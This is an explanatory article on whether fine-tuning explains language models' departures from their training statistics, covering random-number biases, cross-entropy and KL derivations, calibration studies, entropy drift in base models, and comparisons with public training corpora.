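# Does fine-tuning explain why language models depart from the statistics of their training text?

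## What does it mean for a model to depart from its training statistics?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. To make a chatbot, developers train a model to predict an enormous body of existing writing, then train it further, on far less material, to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training is usually called fine-tuning. The resulting chatbots overuse certain words, write near-identical stories, and keep giving the same few numbers when asked for a random one. A common argument is that fine-tuning causes these habits. The reasoning is that a model trained to predict text reproduces how often things occur in that text, so any systematic distortion must have been introduced afterwards.

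Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, 200 times for a random whole number between 1 and 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. For numbers between 1 and 10, 97% of the answers were 7. People lean towards 7 too, though much less. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 respondents chose it.

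GPT-4o may favor 42 because the number is common on the web, where it is a famous joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Or the model may have learned the frequencies badly during the text-prediction stage of training. Fine-tuning could also have introduced the habit, as could the software that turns the model's probabilities into text.

### From text to chatbot

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. In pretraining, the model makes these predictions across trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the training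 algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable.

The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. A commenter on *OK AI can write pretty good fiction now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for a poem about a hamster driving a jeep. One continuation was simply another exam question.

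Post-training is the more exact name for what the argument calls fine-tuning, and it has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen example responses. Preference tuning uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and scores the chatbot's responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the judgements directly, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

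Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text against 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 samples for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR. If fine-tuning explains why models depart from their training statistics, then a small amount of training greatly changes what they write.

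The last step is decoding, the rule that picks tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities. With a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16 at T = 0.5. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

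### Five distributions

People who say that a chatbot departs from its training statistics may have any of several distributions in mind:

1. human writing in general, online or not
2. the corpus, meaning the text that developers used for pretraining, in the proportions in which they used it
3. the base model's probabilities
4. the post-trained model's probabilities
5. the text that comes out after decoding

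Language models are trained on a selected and reweighted sample of human writing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they built the corpus for the successor to OLMo 2. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, non-English text and other unwanted material left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages by topic and estimated quality and repeated the better ones. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Program code makes up about 1.5% of the tokens in their cleaned source pool and 6.9% of the mix they trained on. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would therefore write more code and less repeated page boilerplate than is typical of the web.

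Humans also didn't write all of the training text. Olmo 3's pretraining includes a late phase called midtraining, which uses a smaller, more selected mixture of data. About 6% of the tokens in that mixture are instruction data, and another 8% are synthetic reasoning traces. The web also now contains a lot of chatbot output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, says that even models without RLHF imitate ChatGPT for this reason. A base model could therefore sound like a chatbot because it matches its training text.

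In the most literal sense, a base model departs from its training statistics when it fails to learn the statistics of its corpus. This is hard to check because most companies keep the detailed composition of their corpora private.

The gap between a base model and its post-trained version is easier to study, because anyone with both sets of weights can compare them directly. If the prompts are comparable, post-training is the only difference. Ansari gives base models a short pattern of questions and answers to continue, and starts the chat model's reply with "Answer: ", so that both must produce a number at the same point. However, SFT examples are also training text, so a chat model that opens its replies exactly as its SFT examples do has departed from its pretraining corpus but closely matches its more recent training data.

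Any difference between the post-trained model's probabilities and the emitted text comes from decoding. Someone who counts a chatbot's answers sees only the emitted text, so they can't tell from the count alone whether the model or the decoder is responsible for 156 of 200 answers being 42. Ansari avoids this problem by computing the probability of each number directly, without sampling.

Everyday arguments about chatbot prose tend to ignore several of these gaps at once. In the thread with the hamster poem, one reader complained that AI texts do not look like samples from the distribution of human texts. Another asked whether a base model doesn't produce exactly such samples. The complaint compares emitted text with human writing. The reply works only if the base model matches the corpus and the corpus matches human writing, and the second condition fails by design.

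### Overall and conditional frequency

A word's overall frequency is its share of all the tokens in a body of text. Its conditional frequency is its share of the tokens that follow a given piece of text. Language models output conditional probabilities, but complaints about overused words are usually about overall frequency.

A model can match the corpus's conditional distribution and still use a word far more or less often than the corpus does overall. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens in essays and 1 in 100,000 everywhere else, and essays are 1% of the corpus. Its overall frequency is then about 2 in 100,000. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly, but whose users only request essays, will use the word at fifty times that rate because the users' prompts differ from the contexts in the corpus.

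It also happens the other way round. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that post-trained models produce far too many 7s when they give one random number at a time. When the models write out a whole sequence, the overall frequencies become much more even, but the sequence need not be random. (Counting from 0 to 10 over and over would give perfectly even frequencies.)

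For most prompts, there are no occurrences in the corpus from which to count conditional frequencies. A twenty-word request for a random integer between 1 and 30, for example, may never occur there in exactly that form. Matching the corpus then has to mean something like giving the probabilities that would appear in a vastly larger sample of text from the same sources, and nobody can look those up. Researchers who study random numbers therefore compare models with the uniform distribution instead. That is a sensible standard for a random number generator, but it is not a training statistic. If people favour 7, a base model that has learned from people should favour 7 too, and its distance from uniform would be a sign of faithful learning.

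### Measuring the gaps

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprise of a draw,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if its base is 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit. A 70/30 coin has 0.61 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has none. When a model's output concentrates on fewer answers than the reference distribution contains, researchers speak of mode collapse, and low entropy is its usual symptom. Entropy is blind to *which* answers survive, however. A model that always says 17 and a model that always says 42 score the same.

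Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average negative log probability that a model gives to real text, and it is the quantity that pretraining minimises. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of that loss that comes from using the wrong distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where the data come from p and the predictions from q. Predicting a 70/30 coin with fair-coin probabilities costs an extra 0.08 nats per toss. The measure is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that does happen.

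Total variation distance (TV) is easier to read. It is half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one answer per call, and got A every time in 200 calls. The TV between the request and the result is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability sits on the wrong answer. TV can also put a size on the decoder's contribution: top-p sampling at 0.95 moved Ansari's number distributions by a median of only 0.035, so the decoder is not the main culprit there.

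Calibration is a weaker standard than any of these. A model is calibrated if, for example, outcomes it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. A model that ignored context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be calibrated.

### The argument and its two strengths

A 2026 comment under *LLMs and literature where value actually comes from*, another LessWrong post, lays out nearly the whole case. A base model learns the conditional distribution of tokens on the web, so it should "do common things often and rare things rarely". RLHF then teaches it that moving towards the most common option is a good way to avoid errors, and low-temperature decoding pushes it further in the same direction. With decoding set aside, the argument runs:

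1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the corpus.
2. Base models therefore match the corpus closely.
3. Post-trained models do not.
4. So post-training causes the departures.

Premise 1 is close to a theorem, because the true conditional frequencies minimise cross-entropy. Premise 2 is a further claim about what training achieves in practice with a finite network and finite data. The commenter who posted the hamster poems put it strongly, writing that text from a base model "resembles its training corpus by any statistical measure the model has learned". Read literally, this is nearly empty, because any statistic the model fails to match is one it has not learned. But the commenter adds that for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, this covers more or less any test a person could think of, except deliberately adversarial ones. This addition gives the claim substance, because it could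 turn out to be false.

Even if premises 2 and 3 both hold, the conclusion follows only if decoding plays no part and "the departures" means departures from the training corpus. A chatbot's distance from human writing or from a uniform distribution is a different quantity, and part of it may have existed before post-training began.

The strong form of the argument is that post-training explains *all* systematic departures from the corpus. One reproducible departure in a base model would refute it. The weak form is that post-training explains most of the departures people notice when they use chatbots, so base models may also have errors of their own. TV distance makes the weak form more precise. The distance from corpus to emitted text is at most the sum of the distances from corpus to base model, from base model to post-trained model, and from post-trained model to emitted text. The weak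 claim is roughly that the second of these three distances is much the largest.

Jang and colleagues tested whether base and post-trained models could match a distribution requested in the prompt, not whether they matched their training corpus. Across five requested distributions, three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters missed the target by an average TV of 0.19 to 0.20, and their post-trained versions missed by 0.34 to 0.54. All three base models failed on both of the lopsided five-way targets. Post-training sometimes helped, and on the 70/30 target it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's TV from 0.15 to 0.02. These results seem to favor the weak form over the strong one, but a base model could fail this test and still match its corpus, because web text that mentions a 70/30 split is probably not followed by a fair draw from it very often. The models are also small, and the commenter's claim was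 about one some fifty times their size.

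## Why would a base model reproduce the frequencies of its training text?

A short derivation establishes premise 1, that pretraining rewards a model for matching the corpus. Premise 2, that base models match the corpus closely, needs more support because real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

### The lowest possible loss

Consider a single context, meaning one particular preceding text. Let p(x) be the true frequency of token x after that context, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss there is the cross-entropy

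H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) depends only on the text, so training can't change it. That leaves the KL divergence D(p‖q), which is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log y ≤ y − 1 for any positive y, with equality only at y = 1. Setting y = q(x)/p(x) gives

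−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0.

The sums run over the tokens that occur after the context. Over those tokens, p adds up to one and q to at most one, so the last step holds. Equality requires q(x) = p(x) for every such token, so the true frequencies are the only optimum.

Suppose a phrase in the training text is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611 nats. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1 = 0.765 nats. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the KL divergence of the second model's distribution from the text's. The second model does slightly better when "tea" comes next but much worse when "coffee" does. At 0.99 the average loss rises to 1.39 nats, and at 1 it is infinite. Pretraining therefore works strongly against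 mode collapse where a common continuation disappears.

Training approaches the optimum in small steps. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Each time a token comes next in the text, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If "tea" follows a phrase seven times in ten but the model gives it a probability of 0.9, ten typical occurrences of the phrase raise its score by 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 units and lower it by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 units, so the probability falls. At a probability of 0.7, the increases and decreases are both 2.1 units and cancel out.

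If a model had a separate set of scores for every context, this process would make its predictions match the true frequencies in each one. A real network uses the same weights for all contexts, so a change that improves predictions in one context can worsen them in another. Developers also can't tell from the loss how far the model is from the optimum. They can measure the loss, H(p, q), but not how much of it is KL divergence, because nobody knows the entropy of human text.

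### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Complaints about favourite numbers and near-identical stories are about how often two outputs agree. The chance that two independent draws from a distribution coincide is C(p) = Σ p(x)². Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(p‖q).

The proof treats each pair of draws as a single draw from a distribution over pairs. A coincidence is one event under that distribution, so its probability can differ between p and q by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two pair distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so the difference in coincidence probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence for a single draw. In the tea example,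 two draws coincide with probability 0.58 under the true frequencies and 0.82 under the overconfident model, a difference of 0.24, which is within the bound of 0.39.

The bound can be informative for short answers. If a base model is within 0.01 nats of the true distribution on a one-token answer, the probability that two of its answers agree is off by at most 0.1. So if two answers drawn from the corpus distribution would agree 10% of the time, two of the base model's answers would agree at most 20% of the time. By comparison, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of Jang and colleagues' calls, so two of its answers agree at least 61% of the time.

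An error of 0.01 nats on each of 500 tokens adds up to 5 nats, and the bound becomes √5, or about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing once it reaches 1, which happens at 100 tokens. A low loss per token therefore does not prove that a base model's stories are as varied as human ones. It doesn't suggest that they are too similar either, since real gaps tend to be much smaller than the bounds. Skobelev and colleagues compared 100 small models with an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly, and the median gap was 14% of what a tighter version of the bound allowed.

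A model could have an excellent pretraining loss and still be far from the corpus on the rare prompts that researchers like to test, because the loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often they occur. If requests for a random number made up one context in a million, an extra nat of loss on each one would raise the average by only a millionth of a nat.

### When no easy improvement is left

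In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) looked for a guarantee of calibration that holds even when a model is far from the optimum. They showed that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment that depends only on its output, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, lowers its expected loss.

If an outcome happens in 70% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.7, replacing 0.7 with any other number raises the average log loss. If it happens in only 60% of them, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. The same argument works for squared error and any other loss that is lowest only at the true probability.

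Networks can't make completely arbitrary adjustments, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for gradual adjustments, which change similar probabilities by similar amounts. For squared error, the square of the calibration error is at most the amount by which these adjustments could reduce the loss. If they could reduce it by no more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

Whether large networks meet this condition is a matter of judgement. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers would be enough to carry out a gradual correction, so a well-trained network has probably found any worthwhile one already. Simpler models may be unable to make such corrections. Their example is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They constructed data in which the true probability steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as the input increases.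 A logistic curve cannot match these steps, and the best-fitting one is badly calibrated.

The condition also concerns the loss on new data. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and many became overconfident on new images. Many language models are trained on each text only once, so the text they predict during training is always new to them. An improvement in their training loss is therefore very nearly an improvement in their loss on new text from the same sources.

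### From tokens to answers

Calibration is easiest to check when a single token is the whole answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) checks it on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It groups the options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plots how often each group was correct. The report describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

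Longer answers are harder to check because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted answers into classes by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all belong to one class. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The share of answers in the largest class is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the largest class is correct 70% of the time.

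Nothing in pretraining refers to classes of meaning. To explain why calibration might appear anyway, Nakkiran and colleagues extended the result about adjustments to cover whole answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the most probable class by 0.643, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1, would bring its confidence down to 60% and lower its loss. They proved that, for any way of sorting answers into classes, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such reweighting lowers the loss when the factor depends only on the model's confidence.

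The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture, because they assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that the network could easily learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption by showing that minimizing loss over slightly larger networks would remove the improvements that smaller ones can represent. But actual training takes gradual steps and may not reach the lowest loss.

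They also had to ask when a reweighting is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must change its first token, before it has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the required change has a simple form. The model multiplies each token's probability by

1 + (r − 1)g,

and then rescales. Here r is the factor for the whole class, 0.643 in the example, and g is the chance that the answer will end up in that class once the token is in place. A first token that always leads to Paris is multiplied by 0.643, one that leads there half the time by 0.82, and one that never does by 1. So the reweighting is easy to represent if the model can estimate g. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find it.

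From this they predicted that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot identify the correct one. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, should disrupt calibration because the final answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or RLVR, which do not minimise log loss. SFT does minimise it, so a model could stay calibrated on text like its SFT examples.

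### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The maths questions came from GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths questions only, with a chain of thought. Every prompt included five examples in the desired style, so that base models had a pattern to continue.

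Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 illustrate the size of the calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

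| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The figures around 0.95 are probably not typical of short answers. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded the overlong responses, so these figures cover only the responses they kept. The sentence column is a better comparison, where the error rises from about 0.02 or 0.03 to about 0.5.

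With chain of thought, the order reverses, and the base models have larger errors (0.20 to 0.23) than the post-trained ones (0.10 to 0.15). Base models that reason are underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers is almost always correct, but it often leads by only a small margin because the other attempts go wrong in various ways. Post-training can't cause that error in base models, and the post-trained versions of these three models have less of it.

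Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to produce the original model's final answers to GSM8K questions immediately, with the same frequencies as the original model. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where this training was easy. The training was hard in all the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration errors were also high in those cases. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it matches the theory's prediction.

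They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version trained with SFT and then DPO. This suggests that changing the training objective harms calibration more than further training itself does. But the evidence on SFT is mixed. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on data from widely used languages improved accuracy little or not at all and left models miscalibrated in multilingual tests. This result could be consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on text like the training data. In the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues say that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, and no longer single out reinforcement learning.

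### Why calibration falls short of matching

A model can be calibrated and still give the wrong probability for every prompt. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after two equally common prompts, and the true rates are 0.9 after one and 0.5 after the other. Across both prompts "yes" follows 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Yet its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.2 on each prompt, and its average KL divergence is about 0.10 nats. The model has to learn to tell the prompts apart to fix this, because a rule that adjusts the 0.7 without using the prompt would give both prompts the same new probability.

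Semantic calibration also covers only the most common answer. In pooled surveys, about 28% of people choosing a number from 1 to 10 pick 7. A model could match that share and split the remaining 72% equally between 3, 5 and 8, never choosing the other six numbers, and it would still pass a check of the top answer alone. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their mechanism can't be expected to calibrate the whole distribution, because there are too many possible adjustments to learn.

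Their experiments also compare models' answers with an answer key, which may disagree with the corpus. If 80% of web pages gave the same wrong answer to a question, a base model that reproduced those pages perfectly would be 80% confident in that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test and improved greatly after RLHF. Post-training may have made the model more truthful on these questions by moving it away from what people usually write.

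Conversely, a model might be well calibrated on trivia, meaning that it is right as often as its confidence suggests, while the corpus contains the correct answer in a quite different proportion of cases. The results therefore support premise 2 only to the extent that the benchmark questions and answers resemble the models' training text. Nakkiran and colleagues think this resemblance is plausible for their four question sets because pretraining corpora are large and varied, but they did not compare the models with the corpora.

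They suggest more generally that models should match the true distribution "with respect to all easy-to-learn features". If a network can easily tell trivia from algebra, for example, it should be calibrated on each separately, since otherwise a simple correction for one of them would lower the loss. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's claim that base-model text resembles the corpus by any measure the model has learned, but it is easier to test, because researchers can measure how readily a network learns a feature, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with their extra weights, and then check whether the base model matches the true distribution on that feature. The theory gives no reason to expect a match on features that are hard for a network to learn, even if they are obvious to a human reader.

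## Where do base models fail to match their training text?

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a base model's estimate can't be checked directly. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and defined the language by that model's probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sequences sampled from it, and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 further sequences with the original model's.

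The new models' probabilities were usually too low. That result alone is uninformative, because it has to hold on average. If p is the language's distribution and q is the model's, the average error in log probability over sequences drawn from the language is −D(p‖q), which is negative for every imperfect model. A model's probabilities add up to one, so any probability it assigns to strings outside the language leaves less for strings inside it.

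The model underestimated rarer sequences more severely. Length may explain part of this, since long sentences are less probable than short ones and errors in log probability add up over tokens. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged each test sequence up to 30 times by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens, which produced 15 million strings. The probability had not gone to the most common sequences, but the model gave heavily damaged strings more probability than the language does. It had learned that there are many rare strings, but it gave too little probability to the unusual real sentences among them.

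As the training set grew from one million to 30 million sequences, the errors shrank and then levelled off. The task should have been fairly easy, because the training text was generated by a network of the same kind as the GPT-2 models learning from it. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and text sampled from a small GPT-2 is probably less structured than human writing.

Log loss penalises this kind of error lightly. Suppose a model is perfect except that it spreads 0.1% of its probability over ill-formed continuations at every token. Its loss is only −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001 nats per token above the minimum. But if it writes 1,000 tokens, the chance that it produces at least one ill-formed continuation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The error becomes part of the context for every later token.

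### Long texts become too random

During pretraining, the context is always real text, but when a model generates, the context increasingly consists of its own output, including its mistakes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared models' log loss on human text with their entropy on text they had generated. Expressed as an effective number of equally likely next words, GPT-2's log loss on human text was 23.7 and its entropy on its own text was 61.2. The number was higher on generated text for all four models tested, although for one it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

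They also proved that a low loss cannot rule this out. With an average error of 0.001 nats per word over 1,000 words, their bound allows an entropy gap larger than the entropy of a uniform choice from the whole vocabulary, so it does not exclude any possible gap. They showed that no tighter bound holds for all models.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether larger models have the same problem. They call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy over the texts it generates equals its log loss on human text:

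H(q) = H(p, q).

A perfect model meets this condition because both sides equal the entropy of the human text. An overconfident model fails because its entropy is lower than its log loss. In the earlier example, where "tea" follows a phrase 70% of the time, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a log loss of 0.76. A model can meet the condition without matching the text, though. If it gives "tea" and "coffee" 50% each, its entropy and log loss are both 0.69 nats, even though both probabilities are wrong. A failure in the other direction, with entropy above log loss, is more informative. Log loss is never lower than the entropy of the human text, so such a model must be more random than the text.

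Such a model also has a better version of itself nearby. Take the probability of every complete text, raise it to the power 1 + a, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Starting from a = 0, the log loss changes at the rate

H(p, q) − H(q).

If the entropy is above the log loss, this is negative, and a small positive a lowers the loss. So pretraining has left an improvement unused. That doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who assumed only that pretraining leaves no improvement that a network could easily learn. This one is hard to learn because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Lowering the ordinary temperature is not a substitute, because it sharpens each token's distribution without regard to the text that follows. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the entropy but raised the log loss.

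### Why larger models drift almost as much

To see how the drift might depend on scale, Cao and colleagues analysed a deliberately crude model that treats text as independent draws of tokens, where the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model counts the tokens in a training set of size m, then generates normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in that set. From then on, its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C.

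If the chance of derailing at each step is a small number d, the probability of having derailed by step t is about dt. The expected entropy at step t is therefore about H₀ + dtC, where H₀ is the normal entropy, and it rises in a straight line as the text gets longer. The value of d is the share of the training set made up of tokens that occur exactly once. For large training sets, it shrinks in proportion to

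m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by about 54%. With α = 1.1, the same increase cuts it by only 19%. As α approaches 1, the benefit disappears, because a larger training set adds new rare tokens almost as fast as old ones stop being rare. Word frequencies in ordinary prose have an α close to 1 (Zipf's law). Real models don't derail merely because a word appeared only once in their training data, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the frequencies of ideas and situations have similarly long tails.

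They tested this on 19 base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, and continued each for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. When the entropy rose far enough, the text became nonsense. For example, Qwen2.5 14B's continuation of one Wikipedia passage included "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks".

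The gap varies with language model size roughly as the crude model predicts. The exponents below show how fast the gap shrinks as language models grow, and an exponent of zero means it doesn't shrink.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
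| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model 100 times larger still has 55% of the gap if the exponent is −0.13, and 20% if it is −0.35. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship with α. They also suspect that the newer families do better partly because of midtraining on cleaner and less diverse data. If so, size alone may help even less than the last column suggests.

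This is good evidence against the strong form of the argument, that post-training explains all systematic departures. The drift appears in all four model families without any post-training, and it occurs in ordinary text, unlike base models' failures to produce a distribution that a prompt requests. Cao and colleagues compared the models with samples of human writing rather than with the models' training corpora, and a difference between the two could produce a constant gap. But it would not as easily explain a gap that grows as the model writes, when the loss on the human text does not grow.

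However, the drift makes text too random, while people complain that chatbots' text is too similar. The weak form of the argument, that post-training causes most of the departures people notice, therefore largely stands.

Post-training counteracts the drift. Cao and colleagues compared the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with their post-trained, or instruction-tuned, versions. Instruction tuning generally lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In the largest models the entropy fell below the log loss, so they went from too random to not random enough. The effect of size varied across families, and tuning seemed to make Llama 3's calibration worse. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the configuration of that family's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Where the general pattern holds, post-training corrects an error left by pretraining but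 raises the log loss on human text, which pretraining minimises.

Cao and colleagues proved that a model could become entropy calibrated with no increase in log loss if a second system could predict the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token. The procedure makes tokens less likely if they lead to high-entropy text. It would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so nobody is likely to use it in this form.

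### Comparing models with their own corpora

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, made the comparison that premise 2 is about. They used models whose training corpora are public: OLMo 1B, an early OLMo model, and Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, both from the research group EleutherAI. They took fragments from each corpus, usually five tokens long, gave the model the first three tokens, and compared the next two tokens it generated with the two in the corpus.

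A given three-token prefix may occur only once in a sample, which makes it impossible to measure the variety of continuations prefix by prefix. Wu and Farnia therefore pooled 20,000 fragments. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and scored the similarity of every pair of prefixes and every pair of continuations. From these scores they computed

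exp[H(K_XY/n) − H(K_X/n)].

Here n is the number of fragments, K_X is the table of similarities between prefixes, and K_XY is the table of similarities between whole fragments, obtained by multiplying the prefix and continuation scores. H is the entropy of a table's eigenvalues. Its exponential works as an effective count of distinct texts, which is n when the n texts are completely dissimilar and one when they are identical. Subtracting the entropy of the prefixes from that of the whole fragments leaves the variety that the continuations add.

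| Model | Corpus | Plain sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Under plain sampling, which draws from the model's probabilities as they stand, the effective count is 12% below the corpus for OLMo and 8% below it for the other two. Larger models did no better. Pythia 6.9B fell short by 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 12%. (The corpus figure for Olmo 3 is almost the same as for OLMo 1B, so Wu and Farnia may have compared it with the older model's corpus.)

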